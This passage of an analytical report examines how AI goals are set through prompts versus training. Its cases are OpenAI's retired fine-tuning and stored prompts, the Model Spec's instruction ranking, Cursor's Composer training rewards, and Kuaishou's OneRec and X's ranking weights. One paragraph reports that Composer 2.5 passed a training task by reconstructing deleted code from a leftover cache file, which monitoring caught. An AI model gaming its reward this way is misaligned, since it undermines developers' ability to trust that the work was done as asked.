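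The public evidence isn't enough to separate these explanations. Better instruction following and cheap general models probably did reduce the need for tuning, but OpenAI also limited what customers could tune, and the closure saves it the work of maintaining old models. The closure is therefore weaker evidence for the market argument than the interviews are. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed could choose between tuning and prompting, whereas an OpenAI customer who switches to prompts in January 2027 may do so only because the company withdrew tuning.

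### Tuning elsewhere

A customer who still wants a tuned model has other suppliers. According to Sawers, enterprise customers could still tune some closed models in May 2026, including Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anyone can also tune open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download.

Cloud companies have been making weight tuning easier. In July 2026 Crusoe, which rents out computing for AI, launched a service that tunes open-weight models without requiring customers to reserve machines (Help Net Security, *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, 2026). A customer picks a model, uploads its data and pays until the model stops improving. The customer can then download the tuned weights and run them anywhere. Because the customer owns the weights and can keep using them after a provider retires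 a model, it can train less often, which lowers the break-even volume.

The announcement says that more and more teams tune open-weight models with their own data, but Crusoe sells the service and gives no numbers. One named user, the agent company StackOne, praised its early experience and hoped the service would make its agents cheaper and faster, but did not say that it had left OpenAI. Some customers probably have moved from OpenAI to open-weight models, since people in the forum threads were looking for a replacement, but nobody seems to have counted them. Before the closure, only three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, and they did so because of cost or because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data.

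Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, argues in comments quoted by Sawers that builders have already split into two groups. Voss says a few companies with their own training teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, while most other builders improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing the model itself. Arize sells to the second group. If Voss is right, a count of companies would show that most rely on prompts rather than training, even if the few that train models handle a large share of the queries.

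### Stored prompts move into customers' code

In June 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would retire reusable prompts, which developers could save on its platform and refer to in their requests. It set the shutdown date for November 30, 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own application code. The model still receives a prompt with each request, and developers can change that prompt without any training, so they keep an explicit way to set the model's goals.

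The move does change who can easily reach the prompt. A prompt in application code usually shares the program's change history, so an engineer can see who changed the goal and when. A colleague who could edit a saved prompt in a dashboard but has no access to the code may now have to ask an engineer. An outside auditor would have to ask the customer for the prompt's text, and also for the program that assembles it if parts of the prompt change between requests.

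OpenAI planned to shut down Agent Builder, another platform tool, on the same date, and recommended that developers move to its software kit for agents or to agents inside ChatGPT. Developers who choose the software kit will have more of the agent's design in their own code, beside its prompt.

### Who can read the goal

A system prompt is plain text, but often only the company that wrote it can see it. Suppose the furniture mover from the earlier example uses a language-model agent to book deliveries, and its prompt includes the line "save fuel by steering customers toward days when a van is already nearby". A customer asks for Thursday, and the agent recommends Tuesday. The mover's staff can find the reason in the prompt, but the customer sees only the recommendation.

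Companies have a commercial reason to keep their prompts secret. Because prompts are readable, a competitor that obtained one could easily copy months of work in a minute. There is little direct evidence of how many companies keep them secret. Pan and colleagues had to promise anonymity to the teams they interviewed, and say that the proprietary nature of production agents limited which companies would take part. The summary for general readers that accompanies *Measuring Agents in Production* calls the industry's practices "closely guarded". These remarks are about how companies build agents in general, but prompts are a large part of that work.

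OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, supports this secrecy. It tells the model to generally keep a developer's carefully engineered prompt confidential, even if a user asks to see it. This default protects the developer, who is OpenAI's paying customer, and gives users no right to read the agent's instructions.

Keeping prompts secret affects some agents more than others. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly serve the company's own employees, who might be able to ask a colleague for the prompt. Another 40% serve external customers. According to the interviews, long prompts typically occur in agents that deal with clients, because these agents need many safeguards. So the people who would learn most from reading a prompt are often outside the company that wrote it.

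Even inside the company, a long prompt can be hard to read as a statement of a goal. About half of the 33 respondents who reported a length had prompts of under 500 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Another eight had prompts of up to 2,500 tokens, four of up to 10,000, and four of more than that. The interviews suggest that long prompts grow as teams add exceptions, policies and safeguards. After two years, the mover's prompt might contain the fuel instruction, a rule that overrides it for complaints, an exception for pianos and a warning about one particular street. Someone could read every line and still be unsure which consideration takes priority on a given day.

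Part of the goal may also be specified outside the prompt. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which a program determines the order of the tasks. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The program sets these tasks, and the model decides how to do each one. The builder can also inspect the program, which may be clearer than the prompt, but an outsider who obtained only the prompt would miss what the program contributes.

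Reading an agent's prompt does not replace testing the agent, because the prompt is only an input that influences the model's output. Human reviewers checked the outputs of 74% of the deployed agents whose builders described their evaluation methods.

### Rules that rank above the prompt

The December 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks some instructions above the developer's prompt. The ranking is by source and determines which instructions the model should follow when they conflict.

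1. Root rules come from OpenAI, and no message can override them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can change them through system messages. Developers and users can't override them.
3. Developer instructions come from the company that builds the agent.
4. User instructions come from the person who is talking to it.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the model drops when the instructions or the context suggest something else.

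The names can be confusing because many builders call their own instructions a system prompt, while OpenAI ranks them at the developer level.

If a customer tells the mover's booking agent to ignore fuel and offer every free day, the agent should keep following the mover's instruction, since developers rank above users. If the mover's prompt doesn't specify a tone, the customer can ask for shorter answers and get them. But a company that builds a chemistry tutor on an OpenAI model can't give it the goal of explaining how to make a nerve agent, because a root rule forbids such help and no prompt can override it.

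The ranking makes the prompt a less complete guide to what an agent pursues, because a reader also needs the rules above it. The market has made those rules more open than the prompts, since anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec online. But the Model Spec states how OpenAI wants its models to act, and much of its influence comes through training. A developer can't find the rules as a block of text in the running agent and edit them, as a refinery engineer can edit a temperature limit.

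The fixed upper levels are an advantage for many customers. The mover doesn't have to write rules against fraud or weapons, and the same basic limits come with whichever OpenAI model it uses. These levels are also the part of the agent's goal that commercial retargeting doesn't change. Every developer who uses the model is bound by the same root rules, so differences between customers put no pressure on OpenAI to make those rules swappable.

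OpenAI can change the upper levels while a developer's prompt stays the same. It published several versions of the Model Spec in 2025, and a model trained on a later version may refuse a request that its predecessor accepted or settle a conflict differently. The mover's staff would still see "save fuel" in their code, just as the Denver florist still saw "$40" after Google changed its bidder. They would have to compare versions of the Model Spec and test the new model on their own bookings to learn what had changed.

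## Cursor's Composer: a cheaper specialist for coding

Most of the builders that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote prompts for another company's model, but Anysphere trained its own for Cursor, its program for writing software. In Cursor, a user describes a change and a language-model agent edits the files. Anysphere had long resold access to general models, and in October 2025 it released a coding model called Composer. By May 2026 an independent test ranked Composer third among coding agents, at a small fraction of the leaders' price. Cursor's many customers have very different projects, so a specialist's success there looks like a counterexample to the market argument.

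### From reseller to model maker

In July 2025, Cursor described its product as a combination of its own custom models and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Cursor*). Subscribers had been getting 500 requests a month, with each request to Anthropic's Sonnet models counting as two. But newer models could use many more tokens on one long task, so the number of requests became a poor measure of what a subscriber cost. In June 2025, Cursor changed its $20 plan to limit computing use instead of requests.

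The first Composer competed on speed. Cursor claimed it was four times as fast as similarly intelligent models and finished most turns in under 30 seconds. *Cursor's Composer 2* (Harding, 2026) reports that Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026 at $3.50 per million input tokens, and Composer 2 in March at $0.50.

### Two phases of training

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer 2. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes it cheap to run for its size. The team chose it partly for its speed, running cost, knowledge of coding and ability to predict Cursor's own code.

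The first phase was continued pretraining, in which the model kept training to predict the next token, but now mostly on code. The team did most of this on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised coding examples. To test whether this phase helps later reinforcement learning, the researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each version with identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also received higher rewards.

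The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each coding task several times, and training adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Each attempt ran in a virtual machine with a working copy of a codebase. The model had tools to read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. The team ran a copy of Cursor's production servers so that these tools would work in training as they do for customers.

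### What the reward counted

The team rewarded attempts for correct code, brevity and good engineering practice. It added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for bad habits such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also watched for new habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added a reward to correct one.

A further penalty discouraged unnecessary work:

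C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = ½, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty. On a long task that has already taken 99 units, it takes another 21 units to add 2 points. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly and to keep working on hard ones.

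The training algorithm also affects how much brevity counts relative to correctness. A common method compares each attempt's score with its group's average, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all produce working code, but two score 1.00 and two score 0.99 because they are wordier. Each score differs from the average by only 0.005, but the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the division turns the difference into 1. The result would also be 1 if two attempts had worked and scored 1 while two had failed and scored 0. The model would therefore learn as much from a little wordiness as from a failure. Cursor's team left out the division for this reason.

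Cursor added a method for correcting single mistakes when training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. An attempt can include hundreds of tool calls, so one bad call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool it doesn't have. The trainers insert a hint at that point listing the available tools and record how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This applies the teacher and student arrangement of prompt distillation to a single turn. Cursor used the method on many habits, including coding style and communication, so advice that could have been in a prompt became part of the weights.

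### Prices and scores

The table compares Composer 2 with two leading general models of March 2026. The scores come from Cursor's technical report, and higher is better.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 / $2.50 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 / $25.00 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
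| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* reports the same CursorBench scores and calls OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its summary gives Composer 2's output price as $1.50, but its price table lists $2.50. Cursor's page for Composer 2.5 lists $0.50 and $2.50 for that version too.

CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' real coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark of bug fixes. The instructions are also much shorter than those in public benchmarks, as real requests often are. Because the tasks don't come from public code, models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But the test favours Composer, because Cursor chose the tasks and trained the model in the same software that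 runs the test. Composer 2 scored below GPT-5.4 on both public benchmarks and below Opus 4.6 on one. The rival models' makers also report higher scores than those in the table, including 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench.

The training clearly improved on the base model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench, 25 points below Composer 2. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is uncertain, because Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's test but 73.0 in Moonshot's, which is almost the same as Composer 2's score.

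Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, on which Composer 2 scored 52.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at their default settings, but both scored slightly above Composer 2.5 at higher settings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%.

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, gave Composer 2.5 a score of 62 on an index of coding agents, up from 48 for Composer 2 (*Cursor's Composer 2.5*, 2026). Only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 66 and 65 at high-effort settings.

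| Agent | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5 standard | 62 | $0.07 |

The two versions of Composer 2.5 are the same model served at different speeds. The fast version is the default and costs six times as much per token, so customers who never change the setting miss much of the saving. The general models cost between $1.24 and $2.21 per task at medium effort, and the fast version still costs at least 80 cents less per task than any of them.

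By the break-even formula, a saving of 80 cents per task would repay a hypothetical training cost of $20 million after 25 million tasks. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported more than a million daily users in March. If each gave Composer one task a day, 25 days would be enough. Few of the teams that preferred prompts have close to that volume.

### Narrow in domain, open in task

Composer specializes in a domain, since it is meant only for coding. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, told Bloomberg that it would not help with taxes or write poems. A model specialized in a goal, by contrast, could be one that could only make programs run faster, whatever its user asked for.

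Composer still takes its goal as text. One user can ask it to make a checkout page load faster, and another can ask it to make the same page easier to maintain. The technical report writes the model's choice of its next action as

π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1}),

where x is the prompt with the task, and each a and y is an earlier action and its result. The task is a conditioning input, and users can change it with every request. The team also tests how well the model follows users' standing rules, and whether it leaves the code alone when someone only asks a question. Because users still set the task, Composer is an amortized specialist only in part.

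Training moved Composer's working habits, including how much effort it spends on a task, into its weights. A hospital's software team that wants every change checked exhaustively would get the same habits as a startup that wants a quick, rough prototype. Either team can write its preference into the prompt, and Composer may follow it, but neither can look up or edit the length penalty, which was used only in training. General models also have trained habits, so the hospital would not necessarily learn more about its agent by switching to one.

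These habits can also change without anyone editing a prompt. Cursor says it uses real user interactions as a reward signal for Composer and ships an improved version several times a day. The hospital's agent could therefore work a little differently in the afternoon than in the morning, under the same instructions. Retraining has become routine for Cursor, at least for small adjustments, whereas the premise that swapping an objective costs less than retraining depends on retraining being rare and expensive.

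Composer's behaviour can't be fully predicted from the task text either. In some of its training tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase and was rewarded for passing tests. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from that. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, but someone reading only the instruction would have expected the model to write the feature itself.

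Composer is therefore strong evidence that customers with varied goals won't always favour the most general agent, but only weak evidence that they don't want to set goals at deployment. Software tasks change with every request, so nobody could train a separate model for each one, and a coding tool without a text box would be useless. Preferences about style and effort change much less often, so they are cheaper to train in. Customers can still read what they asked for, but not the priorities that guide the agent while it works. Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes that Composer 2.5 came without a system card, the document in which AI companies usually describe a model's behaviour and risks.

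### Suppliers who were also competitors

Cursor had another reason to train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, so Cursor was buying its most important input from its competitors. The Decoder reports Cursor's estimate that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Claude Code can use about $5,000 worth of computing. If that is right, Anthropic was selling its agent for far less than the computing cost. Cursor had to pay full price for the models it resold, and its consumer subscriptions were reportedly losing money.

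Part of the tenfold price gap would have existed even if Cursor had served Kimi K2.5 unchanged. Anthropic's price for Opus includes a margin, which Cursor avoids by running its own model. Composer 2 also has about as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, so specializing it did not make each token much cheaper to produce. The training instead made a fairly cheap model good enough to replace more expensive ones.

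The wish for independence is a good explanation for why Cursor has its own model, but it was the quality gain that led Cursor to train the model so heavily on code. Cursor could have become less dependent by running Kimi K2.5 unchanged, but customers would then have had a model that scored 36.0 on CursorBench. Cursor says that 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training.

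The risk of depending on suppliers became public in August 2026. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end Cursor's access to its models, on a proposed date of November 12, and would not provide future models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, since Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

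International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, saying that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, so Cursor could have managed without them. It is unclear how much of the rest went to Composer, because Cursor also offered models from other companies. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

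On November 12 OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, but gave no new end date (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on November 30. On December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, but OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

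The dispute can't have prompted Composer, which was already ten months old, and OpenAI's stated concern was Musk's record rather than competition from Cursor. But the dispute confirms that a supplier could threaten to withdraw its models with less than three months' notice. Truell said in November that the company was "continuing to double down" on letting users choose between models. Users who can switch models can also choose between the models' working habits, but only those that some company has already trained.

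### A broader successor

Cursor later moved beyond Composer's narrow focus on coding. On July 8, 2026, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together using a new base model and trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* says the companies deliberately made its training mix broader than Composer's so that it would also be good at work such as finance and law. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) on Grok 4.5 concluded that the Composer line appeared to be dead, at least for now. Cursor says a later model, Grok 4.7, is also for both coding and general knowledge work.

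Handy AI lists Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. That is more than standard Composer 2.5 but less than its default fast version, which costs $3 and $15. So a general model from Cursor's own corporate group was cheaper per token than the specialist most users got by default. Cursor had also gained access to far more computing power through SpaceX, so it had less need to save computing power by limiting its model to code. Composer's narrow focus probably had as much to do with a small company's training budget as with what programmers wanted from an agent.

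## Kuaishou's OneRec: the objective moves into training

Composer's users type a task, but the program that picks the next video on Kuaishou gets no request and works from the user's viewing history. About 400 million people a day use Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. For years engineers set the goal of the recommendations partly through weights they could edit at any time. In 2025 Kuaishou introduced OneRec, a system that moved those weights into training.

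### Three stages and a weighted score

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the older design as a pipeline with three stages.

1. Retrieval selects a pool of candidates from billions of videos. Different routes look for different things, such as videos the user will watch for a long time or videos that are new, and engineers give each route a share of the pool.
2. Pre-ranking uses a fairly cheap model to discard most of the candidates.
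3. Ranking uses a larger model to predict what the user would do with each remaining video. It estimates the chance of a click, a long view, a like, a comment and so on, and the pipeline combines these estimates into one score.

The weights in that score set the objective. Take a simplified version with two outcomes:

score = w₁ × P(long view) + w₂ × P(comment).

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of watching most of a cooking video and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a video of a football argument, the chances are 50% and 5%. If both weights are 1, the cooking video scores 0.61 and the football video 0.55, so the cooking video comes first. If an engineer raises the comment weight, w₂, to 5, the scores become 0.65 and 0.75, and the football video comes first. The order changes when w₂ passes 2.5.

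The predictions don't change, so nothing needs retraining, and the new order applies from the next request. The weights are an explicit goal interface, and the score is an evaluated objective. Anyone who can read the weights can work out why the argument moved up.

But the weights never described the whole goal. Kuaishou had hundreds of goals, which applied at different stages, and the ranking stage can only order the videos passed on by earlier stages. The OneRec team says engineers kept patching one stage and causing problems in another. The team also found the weights hard to tune by hand and disliked applying the same ones to every user.

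### How OneRec picks a video

OneRec replaces the three stages with one model that generates a recommendation much as a language model generates a sentence. The team first gives every video three codes in sequence. The first code stands for a broad category, and the next two narrow it down. With 8,192 possible codes at each level, one of the sizes the team tested, there are about 550 billion possible sequences, far more than there are videos. One half of the model processes the user's history, and the other half generates the three codes of a video to show.

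In the first phase of training, OneRec learns to predict which videos users were shown. The older pipeline chose those videos, so OneRec begins by imitating it, and that pipeline's weights influence the new model through the examples. The team recognized that a model trained only this way could not outperform the system it copied.

The second phase adds reinforcement learning. The model generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of users, and a separate reward system scores them. Training then makes the videos with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. OneRec divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a step that Cursor's team left out for Composer. The finished model takes a user's history as input but no weights, so this is amortized optimization.

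### Where the weights went

The main part of the reward is a preference score, or P-Score. Another neural network learns to predict likes, comments, long views and other outcomes, and combines these predictions into the score, a single number p between 0 and 1. Training penalises the network for each outcome that p predicts badly. Each penalty has a weight, which the team adjusts to make the P-Score favour one outcome or another. The weights have therefore moved from the ranking formula to the training of the network that supplies the reward.

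They still do much the same job there. The penalty in the technical report is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from what happened. With two outcomes, the value of p that minimizes the expected penalty is

p = (w₁ × P(long view) + w₂ × P(comment)) / (w₁ + w₂).

This is the old score divided by a constant. With weights of 1 and 5, the cooking video would get 0.108 and the football argument 0.125, so the argument would still come first. The team says the P-Score adapts the balance of outcomes to each user, but if the weights are the same for everyone, the published penalty doesn't require it to. Any advantage would have to come from how the network learns in practice.

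Changing the balance now takes two rounds of training. An engineer who wants more comments has to retrain the P-Score network with a higher weight on comments, then train OneRec on the new scores until its recommendations change.

The second part of the reward is for valid output. Because most code sequences match no video, the model can recommend something that doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning made this worse, and more than half of the generated sequences became invalid. The team then added a reward for valid sequences, which raised the valid share to 95%. The older pipeline didn't need this reward because it only scored existing videos.

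A third part covers business rules. Without filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's material. The team set a maximum share for these videos and multiplied their P-Scores by a factor below 1 whenever they exceeded that share. This reduced the videos' exposure by 9.59% without hurting watch time. In the old pipeline, the company might have put such a rule in a filter that an engineer could find and switch off, but in OneRec the rule's effect is spread through the model's weights.

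### Most of the gain needed a second look

OneRec can also use a reward model at serving time. The generator proposes many videos, the reward model scores them, and the system shows the best. The team tested OneRec with and without this step for a week on 5% of traffic. The table gives the change in app stay time, the total time people spend in the app.

| Comparison | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
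| OneRec alone, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec with selection by reward, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| OneRec with selection by reward, against the older pipeline without caching | +0.20% | +0.55% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant, and by that standard the generator alone only matched the old system. Likes in the main app also fell 2% with the generator alone, while they rose 2.43% in the version with selection. Almost all of the advertised improvement therefore depends on a step that computes an objective at run time and picks the highest-scoring videos.

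This step is a less readable remnant of the old ranking stage. The company could swap in a different reward model without retraining the generator, but someone who opened the reward model would find network weights rather than a line giving the value of a comment. The step resembles the hypothetical routing agent that scores routes with a second neural network.

The last row of the table concerns caching. At busy times, the existing system answered some requests with videos left over from the user's earlier requests. OneRec took over this cached traffic, about 25% of all queries, so part of its gain came from replacing stale recommendations with fresh ones. When the existing system also made fresh recommendations for everyone, OneRec's gain in stay time was less than half as large in both apps, and likes in Kuaishou Lite were 1.71% lower with OneRec.

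### What made it cheaper

Kuaishou's own team reports that OneRec's operating cost is 10.6% of the old pipeline's, and attributes the saving to engineering. More than half of the old pipeline's serving resources went to communication and storage, because its stages had to pass data to one another. The old ranking model also used only 11.2% of its processors' theoretical capacity when serving users, compared with 28.8% for OneRec. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) similarly attributes the saving to OneRec not having to cache data or pass it between stages.

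Nobody has published a breakdown of the saving, and it can't be worked out from the other figures, since OneRec's model performs about ten times as many operations as the model it replaced. But removing the editable weights can have contributed very little. Applying five weights to 512 candidates takes 2,560 multiplications, while a model of this size performs billions of operations for one user. Most of the computation goes into predicting the outcomes that the weights multiply. OneRec's reward network already learns to predict these outcomes separately, so Kuaishou could probably have kept an editable weighted sum in the selection step with almost no extra computation.

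Kuaishou's 10.6% figure mostly measures the cost of an old architecture, but the break-even formula requires the cost of keeping the objective changeable. The figure should therefore not go straight into the formula as a specialist's price advantage.

The next version supports this reading. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) found that the first version spent 97.66% of its computation reading the user's history and the rest generating recommendations. A redesigned model cut total computation by 94% and used 62% of its processors' capacity when serving users. Both versions had the objective in training, so moving it there can't explain this second saving.

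### A new reward changes what the model favours

OneRec-V2 also learns from what users do, not only from a network's predictions. Its reward compares the time someone spends on a video with the time the same person spent on earlier videos of similar length. For example, a video scores 0.9 if the user watches it for at least as long as 18 of 20 such earlier videos. The quarter of videos with the highest scores count as positive examples, those that users marked as disliked count as negative ones, and training ignores the rest.

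The team compared this reward, based on viewing time, with the older reward model, using the same new architecture for both. In the main app, the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and stay time by 0.27% over the first OneRec. The viewing-time reward raised comments by only 0.9% and stay time by 0.30%. Both running systems take the same kind of input and produce the same kind of output, and neither has a setting that would show that one favors comments much more than the other.

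Kuaishou put the viewing-time reward into the version it tested for release, partly for simplicity. That version raised stay time by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite over the first OneRec. In a separate test, OneRec-V2 answered every request from 1% of users, and views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7% in the two apps. The viewing-time reward has no term for new videos, but the drop may also have occurred because these users lost the special treatment the older pipeline gave such videos, since OneRec-V2 handled only a quarter of the traffic in the main test.

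### Changing the goal after training

The first OneRec team considered it easy to change the business goal. Instead of patching several stages, engineers would add the new objective, such as the content-farm rule, to the reward and train the model with reinforcement learning. OneRec already trains continuously on live data, so a new reward doesn't require a new model from scratch. The team gives no figure for how long the recommendations take to follow a changed reward, but it must take longer than editing a weight, which applies immediately.

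By July 2026, other Kuaishou researchers had criticized training methods like OneRec's. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods "bake preferences into the generator" and make it slow to switch objectives, and that retraining for each change of preference is costly and impractical. They were arguing for their own method, and their experiments compare the quality of the results, not the time each approach needs to switch.

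Their method leaves the generator alone and adds a small reward network that influences each code as the generator chooses it. The system ranks each possible code j by

log P(j) + R(j)/β,

where P(j) is the probability the generator gives to the code, R(j) is the reward network's estimate of its value, and β controls how much the reward counts. R is the log-odds of the desired outcome, log(r/(1 − r)), where r is its predicted probability.

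Suppose the generator gives singing streams a probability of 30% and gaming streams 10%, while the reward network predicts a 5% chance of a click for singing and 20% for gaming. With β = 1, singing scores −4.15 and gaming −3.69, so gaming ranks first. With β = 2, the scores are −2.68 and −3.00, so singing ranks first. An engineer can change β while the system is running.

The engineer can also switch to a reward network for a different outcome. In tests on live-streaming data, guidance by clicks raised the predicted click reward by 3.23%. Guidance by gifts, which viewers send to streamers, raised the predicted gift reward by 5.66% and lowered the click reward by 0.62%. In a two-week live test that used only click guidance, viewing time for live streams rose by 0.689%. The method again lets engineers switch between objectives, but each objective takes the form of another trained network. A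 reader can see which outcome the engineers chose, but not what the network has learned about it.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives engineers back some control over the objectives, in a different form. It argues that a single generator mixes up its objectives during training, because an update for one changes the behaviour of the others. It keeps a shared model and adds a LoRA adapter for each objective. In production, these objectives were watch time, shares and new videos. Each adapter fills a fixed part of the candidate pool. In a pool of 512 places, for example, engineers might give 100 to watch time, 60 to shares, 50 to new videos and the remaining 302 to the general model. They could later move 20 places from shares to new videos without any further training.

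In a live test, this system raised app usage time per device by 0.37% and the measure for new videos by 2.09%. The quotas are easy to read, but they determine only which candidates enter the pool. They can also cover only objectives for which someone has trained an adapter.

These two papers suggest that even an owner with no outside customers changes its priorities often enough to want some controls at serving time. Both are research from within one company, and they don't show that Kuaishou has abandoned the original approach.

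### X keeps the weights in its code

X, Elon Musk's social network, also now uses one kind of learned model for most of its recommendation work, but it has kept a weighted score. It released new source code for its main feed in January 2026, after Musk promised to publish it and to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026)). xAI's *x algorithm*, the description released with the code, reports that every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb were removed. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or respond in other ways. The final score is a weighted combination of those predictions.

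X's first releases showed the formula without all of its numbers. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, helloai found that the weights in the May version were separate constants and that X had not published their values. In August X added the model's configuration and details of its core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* discusses the published values, including 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report to the moderators. As of that release, X's code still applied explicit weights to predicted actions.

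The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023, a net gain. If the chance of a report rises to 0.03%, the report subtracts 0.070, which outweighs the like.

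Outsiders can check this arithmetic and learn from what the formula leaves out. After Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier version, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula didn't appear to count how long users paused on a post. The institute welcomed this because people often pause on posts they don't value. It also warned that platforms change their weights frequently, so a published list is useful only while the company keeps it current. Outsiders also have to trust that the servers use the published weights, and those weights don't show how the transformer makes its predictions.

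X's design shows that a company can replace nearly all of its hand-built components with a large learned model and still keep its objective in a short list of numbers. It can't show what a company gives up by doing this compared with OneRec, because X still retrieves and ranks posts in separate steps. The publication is also weak evidence of market pressure, since it followed a public promise by the owner rather than a demand from paying customers.

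### One owner's objective

Kuaishou and X each decide what their own feeds should maximize. Users don't set the weights, and advertisers' targets are part of the bidding systems. So neither company is a test of the premise that a developer with many customers needs a goal that each customer can change.

Keeping the weights editable could save a lot of training for a company that sold recommendation software to 200 apps, even though it would have saved Kuaishou much less. With X's design, the company could store 200 short lists of weights and let each client edit its own. With the first OneRec design, it would need up to 200 reward models and 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, and more whenever a client changed its goals. Adapters with quotas would require an intermediate amount of training, because clients with similar goals could share the adapters and differ only in the quotas.

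Kuaishou has something like a second customer in its local services business, which sells offers from nearby shops and restaurants and cares more about orders than viewing time. OneRec now handles all of that business's recommendation requests, and in the first tests it raised the value of sales by 21%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* refers to a location-aware version built for this service. Kuaishou has only a few objectives and an enormous number of queries for each, so it is probably well past the break-even point for training separate models.

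## Wayve: one learned driver for many carmakers

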